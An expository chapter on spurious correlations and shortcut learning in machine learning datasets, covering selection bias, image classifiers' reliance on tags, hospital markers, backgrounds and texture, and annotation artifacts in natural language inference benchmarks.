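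Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" goes with positive sentiment in a random sample of real reviews, and that a model built to classify real reviews should use that correlation. So r measures departure from an ideal distribution that need not describe any population of sentences people write. If the target domain is film reviews, the correlation between "amazing" and praise is part of that domain. Calling it spurious makes sense only if the aim is to test whether a model can combine words, which is what Gardner and colleagues want to do.

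Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied with a toy language in which every sentence has three parts, such as "the pizza", "was" and "delicious". Only the verb and the adjective determine whether a sentence is positive, so replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the label. Eisenstein calls this counterfactual invariance. But people in this toy world like pizza and dislike sushi, to a degree set by α. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 75% if α is 0.5. Eisenstein thinks that correlations like this one, between a label and a word that doesn't affect it, are the ones worth removing, because it is easy to imagine a place where people prefer sushi.

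The adjective is different, because changing "delicious" to "disappointing" does change the label. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the label on its own, exactly half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones must contain a negation, so that "wasn't disappointing" is as common as "was delicious". People don't use negation that often. Even if they did, the label would still depend on both words, so the absence of a correlation doesn't show that a word is irrelevant.

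Eisenstein concludes that we cannot identify the harmful correlations from statistics alone, without knowing how the language and the task work. This seems right, and it counts against Gardner and colleagues' blanket claim, though their test is still a good way to find correlations that might be harmful. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) supports Eisenstein's conclusion, arguing that the label really does depend on many of the features people call spurious.

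But invariance does not separate patterns of a dataset from patterns of the world either. If the people who will use a model prefer pizza, "pizza" predicts praise in the target domain, just as matches predict cancer. The word may predict praise only in the dataset if the collector gathered reviews from a pizza festival. The label is invariant to the food in both cases. Eisenstein's criterion also cannot single out negation, the best-known artifact in inference datasets, because the label depends on the negation as much as on the adjective.

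### When selection can be corrected

If a researcher knows the chance that each kind of case enters the sample, they can undo the selection by weighting each case by one over that chance. Hernán and colleagues describe four similar patients in a study, three of whom drop out. The one who stays gets a weight of 4 to represent all four. If the clinic had recorded one in ten of the people with neither trait, giving each of those recorded a weight of 10 would make A and B independent again.

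The method fails if some people have no chance of entry. The actual clinic has no records of people with neither trait, so there is nobody in that group to weight. The weights must also account for everything that affects both entry and the outcome, and Hernán and colleagues stress that nobody can test from the data whether they do. UK Biobank, a health study, recruited about 5% of the people it invited. *Collider scope* reports that 11% of UK Biobank participants smoke, compared with 19% of the general population. Weighting each smoker by 1.7 and each non-smoker by 0.9 would correct the proportion of smokers, but would leave a bias if smokers who volunteer are healthier than smokers who don't.

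The probability that a case enters the sample is often unknown. Bareinboim and colleagues ask what can be recovered by knowing only which variables affect entry and how those variables are causally connected to the others. Their main result is that P(y | x) can be recovered from the selected data alone if and only if S, which indicates whether a case was selected, is independent of y given x. P(y | x) then equals P(y | x, S = 1). For example, if a hospital selects X-rays by something visible in the image, and the diagnosis has no further effect on the selection, then the probability of a diagnosis given the image is the same in the dataset as in the population.

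If the condition fails, two different populations can produce identical data. Suppose 75% of the X-rays in a dataset show sick children, whatever the value of some feature x. This could happen because 75% of children in the population are sick and all children are equally likely to be included, or because half are sick and sick children are three times as likely to be included as healthy ones. Every rule has the same description length on the dataset in both cases, so we couldn't distinguish them with more data or a better compressor.

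A dataset can meet the condition and still allow shortcuts. In Geirhos and colleagues' pictures of stars and moons, the shape fixes the label, so the label is independent of selection given the picture. But no picture had a star at the top left, and Bareinboim and colleagues' result requires every combination of features to have some chance of being selected. If one in a hundred stars and one in a hundred moons had been in another corner, enough data would in principle have determined the right answer for every picture. The result is only about what the data determine, so it does not guarantee that a network would have learned to use shape. A network that went by position would still have been right 99% of the time.

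Selection that depends only on the label is easier to correct. It leaves the odds ratio unchanged, a measure that Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) cover in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*. To recover P(y | x), one also needs to know how common each label is in the population. Half of the lymph node patches in Pizzochero and Ratti's data were metastatic. If only 1% were metastatic in some clinic, and the clinic's patches were otherwise like those in the dataset, a correct probability of 90% under the even split would become about 8%.

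Other outside data can help when entry depends on more than the label. Suppose a set of variables c, such as age, accounts for any remaining connection between entry and the label, so that S is independent of y given x and c. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The first factor comes from the biased dataset. The second has to come from data on the whole population, which must include x and c but need not include the label.

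Berkson was more pessimistic and doubted, in a passage Sackett quotes, that anyone could correct the hospital correlation without collecting data that "would themselves answer the primary question". The formula shows that less data can be enough, but only if you know which variables to put in c. Nobody can identify those variables from the published records for the children's X-rays whose file sizes revealed the diagnosis.

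## Shortcuts in image classifiers

A photograph of a horse may have a copyright tag in the corner, a fence in the background and brown hair in the middle. The tag is unrelated to horses, the fence is somewhat related, and the hair is part of the horse. A classifier can use any of these cues to predict the labels in its dataset better, but they differ greatly in how well they indicate a horse outside it.

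### Marks of the source

The copyright tag example is real. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that computes statistics of small patches in eight regions of a picture and adds up the evidence from them. The other was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. Their average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above the rest, was almost the same, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the neural network.

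To find out which pixels each classifier used, they made heat maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's score for "horse", f(x), and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the score among the inputs that contributed to it, until each pixel p has a share Rₚ. The shares add up to the score:

Σ Rₚ = f(x).

The network's largest shares were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About 20% of the horse pictures had this tag.

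A heat map only suggests which cue a classifier uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on edited pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Pfungst had tested Hans in the same two ways, with blinders and with false cues.

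The tag rule is a shortcut because some of the held-out horse pictures had tags too, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier had "overfitted" the dataset. Four fifths of the horse pictures lack the tag, so a classifier with an average precision of 80% must also have other ways of finding horses. Using a program to group similar heat maps revealed four strategies. Two used the tag (one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures), one used the horse and rider, and one used hurdles and other signs of a riding competition.

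Horses in fields have no tags, so the tag is not a pattern of the target domain. It could belong to the sample or to the collecting process, depending on what counts as collecting again. Collecting more horse images from the same source would bring more tags, while using other sources might bring none.

The neural network also used a shortcut. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating the pixels at its edges. In aeroplane pictures this mostly added plain blue bands, which the network used to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had introduced this cue themselves, long after the dataset was collected, but they missed it when they looked through the heat maps by hand.

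Hospitals also leave marks on the images they produce. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from both hospital systems combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

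A network can do better on two groups together than on either one because the AUC depends on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In the pooled test set, most of these pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone ranks all of those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs, and gives an AUC of 0.861.

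A separate network, trained to name the hospital, identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two systems. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. It is only a plausible guess that the pneumonia model also used the token, though Bell and Wang report this as a finding about that model. Cropping out the token would not have helped much. In a sample of NIH X-rays divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, perhaps because of differences in processing or compression that no radiologist would notice.

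In Indiana, the jointly trained network's AUC was 0.815, down from 0.931 but no worse than its AUC within Mount Sinai or within the NIH. This suggests that the 0.931 was misleading, rather than that the network failed in Indiana. An experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence that the hospital cue does harm. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

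| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is a deliberately created collider. As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the networks did better on the pooled test set and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but networks trained on any of the four unequal cohorts did worse there than those trained on the balanced one.

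The hospital cue partly reflects a real difference between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so pneumonia was probably more common among them. Labelling may also explain part of the difference in recorded pneumonia rates, because the program that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility. The cue predicts the label across the patients of both hospitals, but it can't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which patients have pneumonia, because it is the same for all of them.

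Training on X-rays from one hospital does not remove the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell ward X-rays from emergency department X-rays, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through them afterwards.

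Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on datasets that took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset, with 408 positive X-rays from websites and figures in scientific publications and about 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on it lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The Valencian positives and negatives also came from separate collections, though from the same region, and networks trained on them also did much worse outside their own dataset.

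The drop alone doesn't prove that the networks used shortcuts, because X-rays that doctors choose to publish may show the disease more clearly than ordinary ones, which would make the Valencian test harder. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the odds. These edits prove that a marker can decide a case, but they don't measure how often that happens.

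Some cues remained predictive at another hospital. For example, differences in how patients were positioned followed the same pattern in both datasets, so some of the performance that the networks kept in Valencia may have had nothing to do with lungs. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the performance came from signs of the disease. This is likely, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from these shared cues.

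Later work supports the view that these cues come from how people assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that sharpness and contrast alone distinguished positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, an early public dataset put together by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. If COVID-19 itself caused these differences, they should have appeared in all four datasets. One of the three came from the same Valencian image bank as DeGrave and colleagues' second set of positives, so a dataset that passes this check can still supply shortcuts when combined with another.

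### Backgrounds

Boats are usually on water, both in photographs and in the world. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' tests, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by water at the bottom of the picture. It did well on the benchmark, with an average precision of 70.88%, but it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. This rule fails where boats are out of the water, whereas the tag rule is useless anywhere outside the collection.

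In Bell and Wang's version of the best-known story of this kind, a classifier trained on cows in pastures and camels in deserts mistakes a cow on sand for a camel. They trace the story to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), but that paper contains no experiment with camels. It opens with three pictures of cows and the labels that a commercial service, Clarifai, gave them. Clarifai labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the cows on a beach, its top five labels did not include "cow", and the closest was "mammal". The three pictures illustrate the problem but are too few to show how often it happens.

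Beery and colleagues trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal in pictures from camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. No photographer chooses the scene, and the background at each camera stays nearly the same. The training pictures came from ten places in the American Southwest and were taken on even-numbered days. They tested the network on pictures from the same places on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine new places in the same region. The error rate was 19.06% at the old places and 41.04% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so the mix probably doesn't explain the difference.

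Cropping the pictures to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% at familiar places and 19.56% at new ones. This halved the gap in percentage points, though cropping also enlarges the animal in the network's input, which itself helps. The error at new places was still more than twice as high, so the background outside the box was not the only problem. The box still includes some background, and the cameras also differed in model, angle and lighting. The experiment therefore measures how much the network depended on everything specific to a place, including the scenery and the camera.

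Training on more pictures from the same places barely improved accuracy on cropped animals at new places, which was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Each camera had its own mix of species, so the background could be a clue to which animals to expect. That clue remains useful only while the cameras stay where they are. Researchers still use these pictures as a test, and *WildIng (2026)* pairs them with camera-trap pictures from the African savanna, where both the vegetation and the cameras differ.

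With cows, the regularity extends much further than one camera, and photographers exaggerate it. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common, that 90% of cows really stand on grass and that 90% of camels really stand on sand, but that the figure in a collection of photographs is 99% for both. A code that goes by the background and trusts the photographs needs

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits

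per label in the collection. In the world, the same code needs

0.90 × 0.0145 + 0.10 × 6.64 ≈ 0.68 bits.

This is more than the 0.47 bits needed by a code that uses the correct 90%, but less than the one bit needed without a model. The link between cows and grass also exists in the target domain, and only its excess strength comes from how the data was collected. The rule does its damage in unusual cases. If a farmer's cows graze by the sea, each cow on the sand takes 6.64 bits to encode, and an average over all the cows in the world would hide this.

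### Texture

A classifier that recognises elephants by their skin uses a feature that elephants have in any setting, not one introduced by how the images were collected. It may still misclassify images that a person would get right.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using pictures that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as animal skin or rows of bottles. Four standard networks, all trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, classified every one of these pictures correctly. A style-transfer program then repainted the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of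 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

The score counts only answers that match one of the two categories. People followed the shape in 95.9% of these answers. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%.

A further test suggests why. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small windows of a picture, so they cannot use the outline of a whole object. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet still had the right ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network. Small patches are therefore enough to save many bits on ImageNet's labels. As Geirhos and colleagues ask, "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, the type used here.)

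They then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This left the shapes mostly intact but made texture useless for predicting the label, and the small-window BagNet's score fell to 10.0%. After ResNet-50 was trained on the repainted pictures, 81% of its cue-conflict answers matched the shape. It also handled every kind of distortion they tried better than before, except blurring.

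Geirhos and colleagues conclude that ImageNet's pictures induced the texture bias. The experiment shows that the architecture can learn shape, but not that texture is an artifact of ImageNet. Texture is correlated with object type in the world, and the repainted collection lacks that correlation. A network trained only on the repainted collection had its top guess right on 60.18% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.13% after normal training. Training on both collections and then again on the ordinary one gave 76.72%, so a network can learn more about shape without giving up texture. Texture is a valid cue if the network only has to classify ordinary photographs, but it becomes a shortcut if the user also wants the network to recognise sketches or pictures taken in heavy snow.

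### Preference and reliance

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, challenge the cue-conflict result. They point out that the style-transfer program spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture filled more of the picture. The transferred textures also carried colours and bits of outline. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have pushed them towards shape.

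Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary pictures and measured the effect on accuracy. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid of tiles and shuffling them. A six-by-six grid also broke up the shapes of parts, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

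| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this measure, ResNet-50 depends mainly on local shape, and better training removes much of that dependence. The comparison with people needs some care, because Burgert and colleagues chose most of the pictures by how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them.

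The two results can both be right because the tests measure different things. Cue conflicts measure preference, or which cue a classifier follows when two disagree, while suppression measures reliance, or how much accuracy it loses without a cue. Suppose a classifier adds up points, giving 3 to the category that matches the texture and 2 to the category that matches the shape. It follows texture in every conflict, so its preference for texture is total. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary picture, the right category still gets 2 points for shape and the others get none, so the classifier makes no extra errors and its reliance on texture is zero.

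A classifier can also rely on a cue it does not prefer. If cats and dogs have similar fur, a network needs shape to tell them apart, and shuffling the tiles of an image will lower its accuracy. The same network may still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Preference is the relevant measure for predicting what happens when a familiar correlation reverses, as when somebody pastes a horse tag on a car, while reliance is more useful for predicting what happens when a cue disappears.

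Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape-preference score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose from all their labels instead of a short list, the networks recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict pictures. People also had trouble with the textures. Their agreement about which category they saw was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people's preference for shape may come partly from textures they couldn't identify.

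The trouble with suppression is that shuffling tiles and smoothing surfaces may not do equal damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

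1 − J(altered pictures) / J(clean pictures).

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and smoothly warped them to disrupt shape. When blurring damaged texture as much as warping damaged shape on their scale, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. But blurring also weakens outlines. In their own check, a typical blur reduced one of their two measures of shape to 0.57 of its original value. Their scale also depends on hand-designed features, which may miss information that the networks use. Whether these networks rely more on texture or on shape is still open, and the answer may depend on how one removes each cue.

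The differences between subjects are easier to interpret. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. Disrupting shape did the most harm for everyday photographs. The networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. The alterations differ in strength, but this matters less here because the same alteration had different effects on different subjects. Fields and housing estates have different surface patterns whoever photographs them, so texture in satellite images is probably a pattern of the target domain. Colour in medical images is harder to classify. It can be a sign of disease, but on tissue slides it also depends on the stain, and the two Dutch hospitals in Pizzochero and Ratti's study stained their slides differently. Converting the slides to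 grey removes both kinds of colour, so this test cannot separate them.

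## Annotation artifacts in language datasets

In many language datasets, paid workers write the sentences, whereas image datasets show things that already exist, such as horses or lymph nodes. The workers' habits can therefore affect every example. The best-studied case is natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences are related. The first sentence, the premise, is assumed to be true. The second, the hypothesis, is labeled "entailment" if it must then also be true, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either.

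*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times larger than earlier collections of its kind. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw captions of photographs, but not the photographs. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a definitely false one.

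The sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat, and earlier datasets often didn't specify whether they did. Using captions solved this problem, because the reader can assume that two sentences describing one photo are about the same things.

Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs, giving each of these pairs five labels, including the writer's own. At least three of the five agreed for 98% of the pairs checked, and the majority label matched the writer's for 91%. This agreement shows that most labels were right, but checking pairs one at a time cannot reveal the writers' habits.

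### Guessing the label without the premise

The label describes a relation between two sentences, so one sentence alone should not be enough to assign it. In SNLI, the premise alone does not reveal the label by design, because each caption is paired with one hypothesis for each label. The design does not prevent the hypothesis alone from revealing the label. To test whether it does, researchers delete the premise from every example, train a new classifier on the hypotheses and score it on hypotheses it has not seen. If this hypothesis-only baseline does better than always answering with the most common label, the hypotheses contain information about the labels.

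Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based only on words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset made in much the same way from more varied texts, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

Sending SNLI's labels one by one takes log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits each. A code that gives the classifier's answer a probability of 0.67, and splits the rest equally between the other two labels, takes

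(0.67 × 0.578) + (0.33 × 2.60) ≈ 1.245 bits.

If the classifier did equally well on all 550,152 training pairs, using it would save about 187,000 bits, minus the bits needed to describe the classifier. SNLI therefore contains a large pattern, real in Dennett's sense, that has nothing to do with how the two sentences are related.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. They also cite work on a task in which a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. A classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings had the best result at the time.

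A related problem affects some benchmarks in which a model must find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked the labels in one such benchmark, τ-bench, by replaying the attempts, and could verify a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. In the others, the label follows a convention. If most of a benchmark's failures are of this kind, the label usually marks the point where the agent gave up, and a rule that always answers "the last step" is nearly always right. On only the failures with a verified step, the best score possible from position alone fell to near chance.

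### Where the clues come from

Many of SNLI's clues are single words. In Poliak and colleagues' count, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The captions mostly describe people doing things they couldn't do asleep, so "the man is sleeping" contradicts almost any caption about a man. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because many of the photos show dogs.

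Workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a reason or a detail that the caption left open, such as "tall" or "sad". They wrote entailed sentences by using more general words, such as "animal" for "dog" and "instrument" for "guitar", or by leaving words out. Sentence length therefore also helps predict the label. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

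The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs. Their example of a possibly true caption adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think this example influenced the workers. This is plausible, but they did not compare workers who saw different examples. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried other ways of collecting hypotheses. Hypothesis-only scores fell, but possibly because the new data were of lower quality.

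A hypothesis can also reveal its label for reasons unrelated to anyone's writing habits. In a dataset called SPR, a program turned existing annotations into hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". A reader can guess that the first is true and the second false, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues' network was right on 94% of the hypotheses about sentience, compared with 76% for always guessing the most common answer. They call such cases "a different category of dataset bias". In another dataset, FN+, a program made hypotheses by replacing words in the premise, which sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences like "That is the way the system creations". Bad grammar then became a sign that the hypothesis did not follow from the premise.

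A score above chance shows that the hypotheses predict the labels, but the same pattern may also hold outside the dataset. The clue in SPR would still work in newspaper text, whereas the clue in FN+ depends on a program's errors.

### The "hard" subset

Gururangan and colleagues next asked whether models that see both sentences use these clues. They called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it did not. They scored three of the best models of the time on each subset.

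The strongest of the three models, a network called DIIN, correctly classified 86.5% of the full SNLI test set, 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. On one of the MultiNLI test sets, it scored 87.6% on the easy examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. The other two models showed similar gaps. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts".

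The gap suggests that models rely on these clues to some extent, but "heavily" is harder to justify. The hard examples are the ones the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that used the same clues without the premise would do very badly on them. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right. Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. For instance, mislabeled examples are more likely to end up among them.

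Training only on hard examples would not solve the problem. If we delete every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining examples with "no" are all neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a clue to those labels instead. Deleting easy examples also removes facts the model should learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, kept all the examples but gave less weight to those on which a hypothesis-only classifier was confident. The model's accuracy on SNLI barely changed (89.3% before and 89.1% after), but its agreement with the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. It is unclear whether the lower agreement is an improvement, because a perfect model would agree with the classifier exactly as often as the classifier is right, and Mathew gives the classifier's accuracy as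 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another.

### Word overlap

About 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Deleting words from a premise is a quick way to write something that follows from it. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this clue because it does not see the premise.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models had learned to rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. In MultiNLI's training set, they found 2,158 examples that support the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis are in the premise, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could classify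 those correctly by adding a crude rule about negation, without taking word order into account.

Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, and each rule gives the wrong answer for half of its pairs. The table shows the results for BERT, a language model they had trained further on MultiNLI.

| The rule treats as entailed | Example where it fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where it is wrong |
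|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence made of the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Any complete clause or phrase of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50% in every cell. BERT was right on 84% of MultiNLI's own test examples. Three other models mostly scored below 10% where the overlap rules fail. People recruited on Mechanical Turk also found HANS fairly hard, scoring 76%, but they did about as well when the answer was entailment (75%) as when it was not (77%), so the overlap rules probably don't explain their mistakes.

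BERT scored 0% on the simplest exceptions, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". It could probably tell subjects from objects, because another study had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues therefore mostly blame the training data. Their next experiment supports this explanation, because BERT scored close to 100% on HANS after they added 30,000 similar examples to MultiNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger.

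This fix did not always work on new kinds of sentence. In one run, the only passive sentences in the added examples had hypotheses that did not follow. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses did follow, probably because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence. On a separate set of comparisons with misleading overlap, such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog", training with the added examples raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

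### Limits of partial-input tests

A dataset can pass every partial-input test and still contain a trivial clue. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, proved this by hiding the labels of SNLI in code words. They put A, C or E in front of each premise and B, D or F in front of each hypothesis, following this key:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
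|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each letter occurs once with each label, so if the nine combinations are equally common, knowing one letter saves no bits. Knowing both letters determines the label and saves all 1.585 bits.

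They also looked in the real SNLI for clues that depend on both sentences. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis was right on 70.1% of the test examples. When it was also given the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first classifier's errors. In one example that the first classifier got wrong, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The training set contains several captions of children smiling at a camera, paired with false captions in which a child cries.

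Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a human reader. That judgment seems hasty because people in photographs do tend to smile at the camera, so a reader who knew only that a boy was looking at a camera could reasonably guess that he was not crying. But Feng and colleagues' general point does not depend on this example, because HANS had already revealed another clue that no hypothesis-only test can detect.

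Building a dataset to defeat a partial-input classifier has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues cite SWAG, a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers were chosen to fool a set of simple classifiers. BERT, a much stronger model that saw the full input, then solved it easily. A low hypothesis-only score also means little if the full model does barely better. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers tried to write hypotheses that would fool a model. In the last two of the three rounds, a hypothesis-only model scored about 42%, and the same model given both sentences scored about 43%.

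As with the X-ray files, a model trained on the full input may not use the clue that lets a partial-input classifier succeed. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger, in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), took examples that a partial-input classifier got right and edited the premise so that a different label became correct. For instance, "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a man asleep on a bench, but it follows from one in which everyone on the bench is awake. A model that relied only on the word "nobody" would give the same answer both times. Models trained on the full input often changed their answers correctly, despite strong clues in the hypothesis.

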